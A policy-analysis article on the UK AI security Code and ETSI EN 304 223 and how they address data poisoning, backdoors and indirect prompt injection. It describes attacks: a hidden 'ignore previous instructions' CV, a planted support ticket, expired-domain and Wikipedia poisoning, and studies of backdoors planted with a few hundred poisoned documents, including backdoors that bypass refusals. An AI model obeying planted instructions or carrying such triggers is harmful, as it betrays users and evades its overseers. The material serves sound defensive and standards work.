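# Security codes of practice for AI systems against data poisoning, hidden model functions and indirect prompt injection

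## The three threats and the kinds of rules that address them

A security code of practice for artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of security requirements that a government or standards body asks organisations to follow when they build or run AI systems. Such a code usually has no legal force of its own. The best-known example is the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary document that led to a European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). The standard is usually called EN 304 223. Both documents consist mainly of numbered provisions. Their introductions justify separate rules for AI by citing security risks that distinguish it from ordinary software, including data poisoning, model obfuscation and indirect prompt injection.

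Data poisoning is the only one of those three terms that either document defines. Model obfuscation and indirect prompt injection appear in the introductions but in none of the numbered provisions, so anyone applying the provisions to them has to find definitions elsewhere. That takes some knowledge of how a language model comes to behave as it does.

### How a model learns and what it reads

Developers train a large language model in stages. During pre-training, software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens.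 Nobody can commission or proofread that much text, so developers collect it from the open web. In the next stage, fine-tuning, people write examples of good answers and the developer trains the model on them. People then compare alternative outputs, and the developer trains a separate model to predict their preferences. That model's scores serve as the reward in a further round of training. The later stages use far less data than pre-training, but they can also draw on contributions from many strangers.

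Once a developer releases the model, its parameters normally stay fixed, and it responds to the prompt, which is the text an application sends it. The application assembles the prompt from several sources. In a company's customer-service chatbot, for example, the designers write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about tone and subject. When a customer types a question, the software searches the company's documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model receives the instructions, question and passages as a single sequence of tokens. In an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by calling tools or acting on other systems, this process repeats as the model's output triggers a tool such as a web browser and whatever the tool returns goes into the next prompt.

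The model has no reliable way to distinguish instructions from reference material in its prompt, even though the designers know which is which. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", whereas a database engine handles commands and stored data differently.

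### The threats and their places in the NIST taxonomy

Data poisoning means putting malicious data into a training dataset to change how the resulting model behaves. For example, some publishers distribute datasets as lists of web addresses rather than text, so an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their pages. A developer who then downloads the dataset collects the attacker's text. Vassilev and colleagues give data poisoning the identifier NISTAML.013 and note that an attack may require poisoning only a relatively small portion of the dataset. A narrower class, targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024), changes the model's behaviour on particular queries, such as making it wrongly summarise any text containing a certain name.

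"Model obfuscation" can mean several things, but the meaning that fits best with the other two threats is hiding functionality inside a model. The best-studied form is the backdoor, a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a backdoored chatbot might refuse dangerous requests until the prompt contains a particular word, and then refuse nothing. Someone testing the chatbot without knowing the word would see it behave well. The taxonomy has no class called obfuscation, but two of its classes cover this threat. Backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) covers planting a backdoor, commonly through training data. Model poisoning (NISTAML.051) covers an attacker who controls the model itself, for example by offering a maliciously built pre-trained model. Researchers have found that such backdoors can persist after the next user fine-tunes the model and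 after additional safety training.

Data poisoning and hidden functions overlap because poisoning is a method and a hidden function is one of its possible results. Rules about training data address some hidden functions, but not those a supplier inserts by altering the model's parameters directly.

In an indirect prompt injection attack, an AI system treats text from an outside source as an instruction. The NCSC gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a language model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate has hidden text in their CV instructing the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. The candidate did this without access to the recruiter's software. The NIST taxonomy lists indirect prompt injection as class NISTAML.015. The person typing the prompt is often the victim, whereas in direct prompt injection that person is the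 attacker. The damage depends on what the system can do. An assistant built into an email program might obey a malicious message by forwarding private mail or sending copies of the message to everyone in the address book.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal, the stage of the model's life and what the attacker controls, among other things. The last of these is the most useful for assigning duties. Data poisoning requires control of some training data, model poisoning requires control of the model, and indirect prompt injection requires what they call resource control, the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will take in while running. Each kind of control requires safeguards in a different place, usually from a different organisation. The taxonomy is a voluntary reference, and EN 304 223 lists only its 2023 edition, as a work not required for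 conformance.

### A document planted in a searched database

Suppose a software company lets its support chatbot search past support tickets. An attacker files a ticket that instructs the chatbot, in text staff will not notice, to send anyone with a password problem to the attacker's website. Weeks later, a customer asks about passwords, the search finds the ticket, and the chatbot gives the customer the attacker's web address. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes this attack, using a support ticket or a product review, and notes that a single document can affect every user whose question retrieves it.

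The planted ticket is an indirect prompt injection, although security researchers often call this kind of attack knowledge base poisoning. It is not data poisoning under EN 304 223, because ETSI confines that term in clause 3.1 to malicious data in "training datasets", and no one has trained the model on this ticket or changed its parameters. If the company deletes the ticket, the chatbot no longer reads the attacker's instructions, whereas deleting a poisoned page after training leaves its influence in the model. Vassilev and colleagues also place knowledge base poisoning under indirect prompt injection. This fits their test of control, because the attacker has changed a resource that the model reads while running.

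In a harder variant, the ticket contains no instruction, only a false statement, such as a refund period three times the real one. *ToxicRAG* (2026) studies this kind of planted misinformation and treats it as related to prompt injection but distinct from it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise lists knowledge poisoning and indirect injection as separate mechanisms. The terminology is not settled. Strictly speaking, a planted falsehood is neither data poisoning, since no model is trained on it, nor injection, since it contains no instruction. For assigning responsibility, it belongs with injection, because the same people can stop both, namely those who decide what enters the database and how the chatbot may use it. The technical defences differ, however, because a filter that looks for instructions will not catch a false statement.

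The classification matters because EN 304 223 assigns duties by role. A Developer creates or adapts the AI model or system, a System Operator deploys it, and a Data Custodian controls the permissions and integrity of its data. One organisation can hold several roles. If the planted ticket counted as data poisoning, the obvious provision would be 5.2.4-2, under which Developers "shall document how they obtained the public training data". But the Developer of the underlying model may be a supplier that has never seen the ticket, so even complete records of that data might not help.

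If the problem is treated as injection, the relevant rules apply closer to the chatbot. Provision 5.1.2-6 requires Developers and System Operators to give the AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs for its functions. Under Provision 5.2.1-4.1, Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians "shall apply checks and sanitisation to data and inputs". ETSI's definition of a Data Custodian covers data that a model or system uses "to function", which is broad enough to include a searched database, so whoever runs the ticket archive also has this duty.

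However, 5.2.1-4.1 calls for these checks when "designing the model" and again when user feedback or continuous learning leads to model revisions. The arrival of a ticket after launch is neither event. A generous reading would extend the checks to later inputs, but a strict one would impose no duty when the attack happens. If the company later fine-tunes its model on old tickets, the same ticket enters a training dataset and becomes data poisoning too, and adapting the model makes the company a Developer.

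### From guideline to statute

Whether anyone has to obey a provision depends on the kind of document that contains it. Seven kinds matter for AI security.

| Instrument | Who writes it | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | A public agency or expert body | Nothing in law |
| Voluntary code | Usually a government department | No penalty, but the organisation cannot truthfully claim to follow the code |
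| Technical specification | A committee of a standards body, which at ETSI also approves it | The organisation cannot claim conformity |
| European standard | A standards committee; at ETSI, national standards organisations approve it | The organisation cannot claim conformity |
| Harmonised standard | A European standards body, at the European Commission's request | The company loses a presumption of compliance with the related EU law and must show compliance another way |
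| Contract term | The parties to the contract | Breach, for which the other party can seek a remedy |
| Statute | A legislature | Whatever enforcement the statute provides, such as fines or orders |

The NCSC's 2023 *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, endorsed by 19 international partners, rank below both technical specifications and European standards, which differ mainly in procedure. ETSI's *Understanding standards* describes the technical specification as the form to use when requirements must be available quickly, while a European standard goes to a weighted national vote at ETSI. Adoption of a European standard also creates duties for national standards bodies, which had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse EN 304 223 as a national standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it.

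That deadline applied to standards bodies and placed no new obligation on companies. ETSI quotes the World Trade Organization's definition of a standard, which includes the words "with which compliance is not mandatory". CENELEC, the European body for electrotechnical standards, likewise lets users choose whether to follow a European standard or, where the two do not conflict, only the national regulation. A harmonised standard mainly gives companies a stronger incentive to comply. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. ETSI published EN 304 223 as an ordinary European standard that lists the EU's AI Act only as an informative reference.

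Statutes and contracts can both make a voluntary document binding. ETSI's *The Standards Ecosystem* (2023) gives the example of an EU directive on the accessibility of public-sector websites and apps, which refers to the standard EN 301 549. A customer can get a similar effect by writing a standard into a purchase agreement. The agreement has to supply the remedy, because ETSI's drafting rules keep contractual matters such as claims and guarantees out of standards. EN 304 223 does, however, refer to contracts in places. Under provision 5.2.2-6, for example, organisations that rely on cloud services should have agreements that support compliance with the standard's infrastructure requirements.

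### "Shall" and "should"

The verb in a provision shows whether it is a requirement or a recommendation. In its drafting rules, ETSI (2026) reserves "shall" for requirements "strictly to be followed in order to conform to the standard" and uses "should" for a course of action that it prefers but does not necessarily require. Provision 5.1.2-7 contains both: a Developer or System Operator that works with an external provider *shall* carry out a due diligence assessment and *should* ensure that the provider adheres to the standard. An operator that assesses a supplier, learns that it follows none of the standard and hires it anyway can still claim conformity on that point, because it has disregarded only the recommendation.

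ETSI's editorial guidance also bars the stronger verb, "shall", from technical reports, which are purely informative. The implementation guide that accompanies EN 304 223 is a technical report, so it can explain or illustrate a provision but cannot add a requirement.

In a voluntary code, "shall" means that an organisation must do something if it wants to say that it follows the code. The UK government makes this explicit by defining the word as indicating "a requirement for the voluntary Code". A legal duty needs another source, such as legislation or a contract. A developer that keeps no record of where its public training data came from fails provision 8.2 of the UK code, but the code gives no one the power to punish it. The same omission might still break a different rule. If the data includes personal information, data protection law applies regardless of the code. If the developer has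 promised in a contract to meet provision 8.2, the customer can enforce that promise.

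## How the UK code was written and became a European standard

UK officials had settled almost all of the wording of EN 304 223 before ETSI published any of it. Each of the European standard's 72 numbered provisions has a counterpart in the UK Code in nearly the same words. Most of the reasons for the standard's requirements and omissions therefore come from a 2024 UK consultation.

### The guidelines and the first draft

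In November 2023 the NCSC published its *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) then turned this advice into a draft code of numbered provisions under 12 principles. The UK government published the draft on 15 May 2024 in its *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*. The draft's footnotes link ten of the principles to passages in the guidelines, and some principles reuse the guidelines' headings, such as "Secure your supply chain", word for word.

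DSIT also drew on research it had commissioned. A literature review by Peter Garraghan of the company Mindgard found 45 separate recommendations in 67 sources. The market research firm IFF Research surveyed 350 businesses that were using or considering AI, and 47% had no security practices specific to it. Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University collected 22 examples of attacks on AI systems, but only a few of these had happened outside research.

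The government proposed a voluntary code for the UK, and then a global standard based on that code. It chose ETSI for the standard because industry has a key role there, ETSI's standards are free and its process is usually fast.

### What respondents objected to

The consultation was due to close on 10 July 2024 but ran until 9 August. It drew 123 responses, which DSIT summarised in its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). Of the 116 people and organisations that answered the main question, 80% agreed with the two-step plan, 11% disagreed and 9% did not know. The introduction to the UK Code repeats the 80% figure, which measures support for the plan, not for the wording of any provision. Some opponents saw no need for a new standard, while others wanted mandatory requirements at once.

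Between 83% and 90% of those who answered supported each of the 12 principles, and the supply chain principle had the least support. Support was much lower on two questions about how the code would work. The four roles in the draft were accepted by 62% and rejected by 29%. When asked whether the provisions were detailed enough, 45% said yes, 32% said no and 23% did not know.

DSIT called that 45% "a majority", although it was less than half. It gave this level of support and its wish to avoid a prescriptive code as its reasons for not adding sub-provisions. Yet even among respondents who had answered yes and then elaborated, the most common request was for more detail. DSIT provided this detail in a separate implementation guide. John Sotiropoulos of the technology company Kainos wrote the guide, according to DSIT's web page for the Code, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025). DSIT,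 the NCSC and the UK's data protection regulator reviewed it, according to the NCSC's slides, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*.

Half of the 100 respondents to another question wanted further provisions. Many of their suggestions concerned ethics, bias or safety, and DSIT rejected those as outside the scope of a security code. It accepted the suggestion to cover the retirement of AI systems, which became Principle 13. On cost, 62% of the 65 organisations that answered expected financial or other effects, but very few supplied figures, so the consultation gives no usable estimate of compliance costs.

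Few of the responses came from Europe outside the UK, although the text would become a European standard. Of the 72 organisations that gave the location of their headquarters, 54% were in the UK, 26% in North America and 7%, or about five organisations, in the rest of Europe. Other European countries had their formal say later, through ETSI's approval procedure, when the provisions were already in place.

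### What changed between the draft and the Code

The consultation changed the substance of several provisions, but the number of provisions fell only from 73 in the draft to 72 in the published Code.

| Draft, May 2024 | Code, January 2025 | Reason DSIT gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1.1: review security awareness content at least every six months | 1.1: review it regularly | Avoid being overly prescriptive |
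| 3.1.2: Developers *shall* list attackers' motives and possible routes | Moved to the implementation guide | Avoid being too prescriptive |
| 4.1: Developers and System Operators *shall* provide safeguards around model outputs through non-AI components and processes | 4.1: they *should* maintain capabilities for human oversight | Some respondents misread the principle, others found it burdensome |
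| 5.3: System Operators *shall* be able to restore a known good state | 5.3.1: they *should* ensure that this is possible | Feedback |
| 7.3.1: Developers and data controllers *shall* validate that public training data will not compromise security | 8.2: Developers *shall* document where the data came from and how they use it | None specific to this change |
| 8.1.1: documentation *should* include cryptographic hashes or signatures | 8.1.2: Developers *shall* release hashes for model components that they share | Feedback |
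| 9.2.2: evaluations *should* involve red teaming or other adversarial testing | Removed; 9.2 and 9.2.1 cover testing in general terms | Too prescriptive, with no agreed international framework for red teaming |
| 10.3: Developers *should* give End-users guidance on secure use | 10.2: System Operators *shall* give them accessible guidance | Feedback |

Red teaming means having testers attack a system as a real adversary would. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, which lets a recipient check that nobody has altered the file.

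Some of these changes made the Code stricter, but the protections it lost matter more for the three threats named in its introduction. A non-AI safeguard, such as software that blocks payments to unknown accounts, works even if the model has obeyed a planted instruction. The draft required such safeguards, whereas the Code recommends human oversight. Similarly, validating training data can keep poisoned material out of a model, while a record of the data's origin mainly helps an investigator afterwards. Provision 5.4.1 of the Code does keep a general duty to check and sanitise data.

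The draft came closest to addressing indirect prompt injection in a note to provision 3.1.2 about attackers who poison data that might later be "used by, or sent to, the model". The Code omits both the note and the provision. Provision 2.2 replaced them with a broader duty, under which Developers and System Operators must ensure that AI systems are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. A few respondents had proposed wording for provision 2.2.

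The draft recommended that System Operators log all inputs and outputs. Provision 12.1 of the Code makes logging a requirement, but for "system and user actions" instead of all inputs and outputs. A web page that a chatbot has read was plainly an input under the draft, but whether the Code requires an operator to keep a copy of it depends on how broadly the operator interprets "actions".

Some provision numbers in DSIT's response differ from those in the published Code. For example, the provision on documenting training data is 7.3 in the response but 8.2 in the Code.

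### From Code to European standard

The government had planned to submit its text to ETSI in September 2024, but it did not publish the final Code until 31 January 2025. ETSI published the provisions as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and the implementation guide as a technical report, TR 104 128, in May. The specification entered the approval procedure for European standards on 8 September, and ETSI adopted it as EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025.

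ETSI renumbered the provisions by clause, so provision 8.2 of the Code became 5.2.4-2. It also widened the definition of a System Operator to include organisations responsible for a system's ongoing maintenance, and added notes on how the roles relate to those in the EU's AI Act.

The most consequential change between ETSI's two versions was to the status of 21 outside publications, including OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* and a quick guide from Google. ETSI listed them in the April specification as "necessary for the application" of the text. On a strict reading, a company could not apply the specification without them. The European standard lists them as informative only, so conformity no longer depends on any of them.

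Otherwise ETSI edited lightly, and some flaws remained. The definition of End-users in EN 304 223 still refers to "the voluntary Code". DSIT added Affected Entities to take account of people and technologies affected by AI, but the standard defines them as those "not directly affected", presumably meaning indirectly affected. Provision 5.2.1-4.1 directs readers to clause 5.2.2 for provisions on open source, but that clause contains none. The 2024 draft has the same cross-reference under the older numbering.

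### Whether the UK has updated its Code to match

In January 2025 the UK government promised to update its Code and guide to mirror the ETSI versions, but it does not appear to have done so. A year later, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), by the trade association techUK, reported that the update would come soon. In May 2026 DSIT's page for the Code still listed no change since its publication. In July DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) said the update was still to come "shortly".

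That same month the government's cyber security team left DSIT for a new Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). The September issue of DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026), which reported the move, had no item on the Code. There was no sign of an aligned version by November 2026.

The delay has little effect on what organisations have to do, since the provisions are nearly identical, but it leaves two numbering systems and two sets of definitions in use. A contract that refers to "provision 8.2" has to specify the UK Code, and a company that only maintains an AI system is clearly a System Operator under EN 304 223 but not under the Code. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Aligning AI and Cybersecurity*, an account of a discussion about the Code, gives avoiding duplicated effort as one reason to harmonise the Code with international standards.

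### Phases and principles

Both documents group their 13 principles into five phases of an AI system's life. Secure design covers staff training, design decisions, threat analysis and human responsibility. Secure development covers assets, infrastructure, suppliers, documentation and testing. Secure deployment has a single principle, on communication with users. Secure maintenance covers updates and monitoring, and secure end of life covers the disposal of data and models.

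| Phase | Principles | Provisions containing "shall" | Provisions with only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1–4 | 18 | 8 |
| Secure development | 5–9 | 22 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 11–12 | 3 | 5 |
| Secure end of life | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| All phases | 1–13 | 49 | 23 |

In these figures for EN 304 223, each numbered item is one provision, including the 21 sub-provisions such as 5.2.1-4.1, and any item containing "shall" is a requirement. Four of the 49 requirements (5.1.2-7, 5.1.3-1, 5.1.3-2 and 5.2.4-1) also contain a recommendation. Counting by sentence would give a higher total because some provisions contain several duties.

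Design and development account for 57 of the 72 provisions. Maintenance is the only phase in which recommendations outnumber requirements. Principle 12, for example, requires System Operators to keep logs ("shall") but only recommends that they analyse them ("should"). An operator could record a successful attack, never look at the record and still conform on that point. This weakness matters most for indirect prompt injection, because the attacker's text usually arrives while the system is running.

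### Who has to do what

The draft's four roles were Developers, System Operators, data controllers and End-users. Respondents objected that "data controller" already has a meaning in data protection law, so DSIT replaced it with Data Custodian. DSIT also extended the definition of a Developer beyond those who create an AI model or system to include those who adapt one, to reflect how people reuse open-source models. Affected Entities became a fifth group, but no provision gives them duties. End-users have one duty, under provision 5.2.1-4, which is to help protect sensitive data against unauthorised access.

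An organisation that holds several roles has the duties of each. Suppose a bank fine-tunes an open model on its customers' letters and uses the result to draft replies. It is a Developer because it has adapted the model, a System Operator because it has deployed it and a Data Custodian because it controls the letters. The company that trained the original model is also a Developer. Under provision 5.1.3-2, Developers must tell System Operators about security threats that they cannot resolve. For threats arising from the bank's own fine-tuning, the bank is both Developer and System Operator, so one of its teams must warn another. A bank that rents a finished chatbot and changes nothing is only a System Operator, and depends on its supplier for these warnings.

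The UK Code includes a table of typical cases, which ETSI left out. The table is useful for borderline cases, such as a company that sells models without developing or deploying them, which is probably outside the Code. But one row describes an organisation that creates an AI system for in-house use as likely to be a Developer, and doesn't mention that it is also a System Operator. Under the Code's definitions, an organisation that creates a model and deploys it internally is both, so it is safer to rely on the definitions than on the table.

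Every principle except Principle 10 begins with a line stating to whom it primarily applies. Developers appear in 12 of these lines, System Operators in 11 and Data Custodians in three. The lines do not always match the provisions under them. Principle 7, on the supply chain, lists Data Custodians, yet none of its provisions mentions them. The 2024 draft of this principle gave data controllers duties to help validate public training data and to monitor its sources. DSIT removed those duties but left the role in the line. Provision 5.1.2-5 places a duty on Data Custodians, although the line for its principle omits them. An organisation working out its obligations therefore has to read the individual provisions.

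### The introduction compared with the provisions

DSIT added the introduction's list of threats after the consultation, when it rewrote the draft code's background section. It said that answers to a question about additional risks had helped shape the new introduction. DSIT also held workshops with the NCSC to make sure that the Code addressed the risks respondents had raised. But the provisions still name only data poisoning among the three threats, and ETSI kept this mismatch between the introduction and the provisions in its standard.

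Data poisoning has a formal definition, but the phrase occurs in only three provisions of EN 304 223, and never in a sentence containing "shall". Under 5.1.3-1, threat modelling *should* address it, along with two attacks that extract information about training data. In 5.2.4-2.1 it is part of the reason Developers *should* record sources and dates, and in 5.4.2-2 it is an example of what System Operators *should* look for in their logs. Two requirements use related words: 5.2.4-2 mentions "poisoned" data as the reason for documenting public sources, and 5.2.2-2 mentions attempts to "poison a model" through its programming interface.

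A provision can cover a threat without naming it. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with "specially crafted inputs", which describes indirect prompt injection well. The duty to withstand adversarial attacks, now provision 5.1.2-2, therefore applies to it. That duty fits hidden functions less well. A crafted input may trigger a backdoor, but the supplier or attacker inserted the backdoor earlier, when the model was being made. General duties to assess outside components and to re-run evaluations on released models are more relevant to that problem.

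### Whether general wording is a strength

The main argument for general wording is that it outlasts particular attacks. A duty to withstand adversarial attacks covers a technique invented next year without amendment. In the call for views, the UK government defended a principles-based approach as flexible, adaptable over time and less burdensome. DSIT later moved a detailed provision on the characteristics of machine learning into the guide so that the Code would stay relevant as technology changed. The Code's history supports this argument, because the government has apparently gone 22 months without making a promised and largely editorial update. Any list of named attacks in the Code would probably still date from January 2025.

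Compliance is hard to judge because Provision 5.1.2-2 does not specify which attacks a system must withstand, how many attempts a tester should make or what attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) is acceptable. One company might try 20 well-known injections on its chatbot, while another hires specialists for a month, and both could offer the results as evidence. Provision 5.1.3-1.3 also lets System Operators consider cost and their own tolerance for risk when they choose controls. An assessor can check that a company made and recorded a decision, but the provision itself gives little basis for showing that the decision was wrong. ETSI gives guidance on assessment in a separate specification, TS 104 216.

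Durability is a good reason to leave the names of attacks out of requirements, but it does not justify everything that DSIT removed. DSIT also removed a review "at least every six months", which names no attack and would not have gone out of date, and an assessor could have checked the dates. Provision 5.2.4-2.1, which recommends recording the web address of each scraped page and the time of collection, is just as specific and will remain useful however poisoning techniques develop. A comparable provision for indirect prompt injection could require a list of every outside source whose text can enter a model's prompt. The nearest equivalent in EN 304 223 is the inventory of assets under provision 5.2.1-1, which must include the connections between assets but not the text that passes through them.

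## Requirements against poisoned training data

EN 304 223 covers nearly every step from collecting a dataset to running the finished model, but most of its provisions help with data poisoning only after it has happened. The reason, according to Provision 5.2.4-2, is that "discovery of poisoned data is likely to occur after training (if at all)". The most specific provisions therefore concern records for tracing poisoned data.

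### From collection to recovery

Seven provisions matter most. In the order in which they apply to a dataset, they are:

| Stage | Provision | Who acts | Verb | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 5.2.4-2 | Developers | Shall | Document how they obtained public data, where it came from and how the model uses it |
| Collection | 5.2.4-2.1 | Developers | Should | Record the source, such as the page's URL, and the date and time |
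| Preparation | 5.2.1-4.1 | Developers, System Operators, Data Custodians | Shall | Check and sanitise data and inputs |
| Training | 5.2.2-3 | Developers | Shall | Use separate environments with least privilege |
| Access for customers | 5.2.2-2 | Developers | Shall | Control attacks made through the model's programming interface (API) |
| Operation | 5.4.2-2 | System Operators | Should | Analyse logs for anomalies |
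| Recovery | 5.2.1-3.1 | System Operators | Should | Ensure that they can restore a known good state |

A Developer could probably meet 5.2.4-2 by writing that it crawled public web pages in 2025 and used them for pre-training. Only the recommendation, 5.2.4-2.1, mentions the address of each page and the time of download. ETSI explains there that these details let Developers check whether a reported attack was in their datasets.

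Provision 5.2.1-4.1 is the only requirement in the table aimed at removing poisoned documents before training, since ETSI's definition of sanitisation includes removing malicious content. But it does not specify a method or how much of the data to inspect, whereas China's rules set sampling thresholds. The duty also depends on each organisation's access to the data. A company that fine-tunes a purchased model can check its own examples but usually cannot check the supplier's pre-training data.

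Separate training environments protect data that a Developer already holds. Under least privilege, an employee or intruder in another part of the company cannot quietly add documents to the dataset. Separation does not protect against a web page that was already malicious when the crawler fetched it.

ETSI's example for the API is a limit on how often a customer can call the model. This limit helps against data poisoning only if the Developer trains on what customers send, such as their ratings of answers.

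Under 5.2.1-3, System Operators must have disaster recovery plans that account for attacks on AI, but ETSI only recommends that they be able to return to a known good state. For ordinary software, that usually means reinstalling a backup from before the attack, but when a model has been poisoned, nobody may know which version was the last good one.

### Signatures, expired domains and edited pages

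The US National Security Agency (NSA) gives more practical advice in *AI Data Security* (2025), published jointly with CISA, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CISA announced the document on 22 May in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), which recommends the non-binding guidance to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

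Much of the advice is about showing that nobody has tampered with a dataset. Organisations should prefer authoritative sources and digitally sign the original data. Anyone who revises the data should sign the revision. Organisations should also keep the provenance record in a signed database that allows additions but no changes. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the developer aborts the run and audits the data.

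A signature shows that data has not changed since it was signed, but not that it was clean at the time, because a developer can also sign a poisoned web page. How much signatures and hashes help therefore depends on whether a trustworthy original ever existed. The NSA guidance describes three situations that differ in this respect.

One way to poison a dataset distributed as a list of web addresses is to buy expired domains on the list. Buying enough of them often costs about $1,000, and about $60 for COYO-700M, a large collection of captioned images. A good remedy is for the curator to publish a cryptographic hash of each item along with its address, so that anyone who downloads the item later can discard it if the hash does not match. However, this check also rejects pages whose owners have made innocent changes.

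Hashes are less useful for Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month at known times. An attacker can edit a page just before the snapshot, so that the malicious version is copied before another editor reverts it. The guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia in this way. It recommends that Wikipedia randomise the order it copies pages in, or freeze edits long enough to review them. Both measures rely on a reviewer noticing the edit.

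A general crawl of the web has no trusted original to hash and no editor to revert changes. The agencies suggest relying on consensus instead, for example by using an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. They advise organisations that cannot check the data properly not to use web crawls, at least for now. Few developers of large language models could follow that advice, because crawls supply most of their pre-training text. The agencies acknowledge that it is still "impractical to prescribe precise methods" for filtering data on that scale, which may partly excuse the vagueness of provision 5.2.1-4.1.

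### How many poisoned documents an attack needs

The guidance also suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples if there are few of them. An experiment published five months later suggests that this protects poorly against backdoors.

Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The standard training run used about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models processed 260 billion tokens. They trained some of the smaller models on half or double the usual amount of text.

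The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally without it. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded.

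The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, with rises of more than 200. This held even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training data, so a Developer gains little by diluting them with more clean text.

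The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, with a more harmful backdoor. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack success rate when the number of poisoned examples stayed the same.

The figure of 250 applies to a harmless behaviour, which the researchers chose partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether this backdoor survives the fine-tuning and safety training that developers normally carry out before release. In a separate test of a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German, continued training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic writes in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. It also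 points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting a chosen page into a training dataset at all, and that someone who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

Later work shows that the number of poisoned examples needed depends heavily on the behaviour being implanted. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a threshold of about 50 for a backdoor that makes fine-tuned models comply with harmful requests. *SilentCall* (2026) studied hidden tool calls in a 4-billion-parameter model. Across its 161 fine-tuning runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common at about 1,000. In both studies, as in Souly and colleagues' work, the size of the clean dataset made little difference.

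In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested the original study's main gap more closely in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pre-training data, then used clean data to turn each model into an AI agent. The backdoor was designed to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. When poison made up 0.1% of the pre-training tokens, the backdoor survived all the later training. The largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts containing one kind of trigger and 10.5% of prompts containing another. The smaller agents did so less often.

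However, that is roughly 240 times as many poisoned tokens as the 250 documents contained. When Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents, the attack never worked. With 2,500, it worked on 1.4% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter agent. It is also unclear whether a constant number of documents is enough for this behaviour, since with 50,000 documents the attack worked on 20.8% of prompts in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8% in the larger one. Those were single training runs, so chance could explain some of the difference.

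Other poisoning can fade with later training. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, used poisoned text to make models favour one company over a rival, without any trigger. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the bias fell from 19 percentage points after pre-training to 2.6 after clean fine-tuning. Their smallest model kept much more of the bias. A Developer therefore cannot assume either that later training will remove the effects of poisoned data or that they will persist. None of these experiments used models with more than 13 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models are much bigger.

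### What filters and monitoring can catch

Developers already filter web text before training on it, mainly to improve its quality. Graf and colleagues estimated how much poison would get through if it were planted in public comment sections. They replaced existing comments in copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and posted nothing to live sites. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section, 71.9% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page reaches the training data.

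At that rate, an attacker would need to target between 100,000 and a million pages to place 250 documents, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. The filters did little to distinguish poisoned comments from ordinary ones, as 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments passed them. Having a model rewrite the text before training worked better against some kinds of poison, removing gibberish but leaving about two-thirds of planted false claims.

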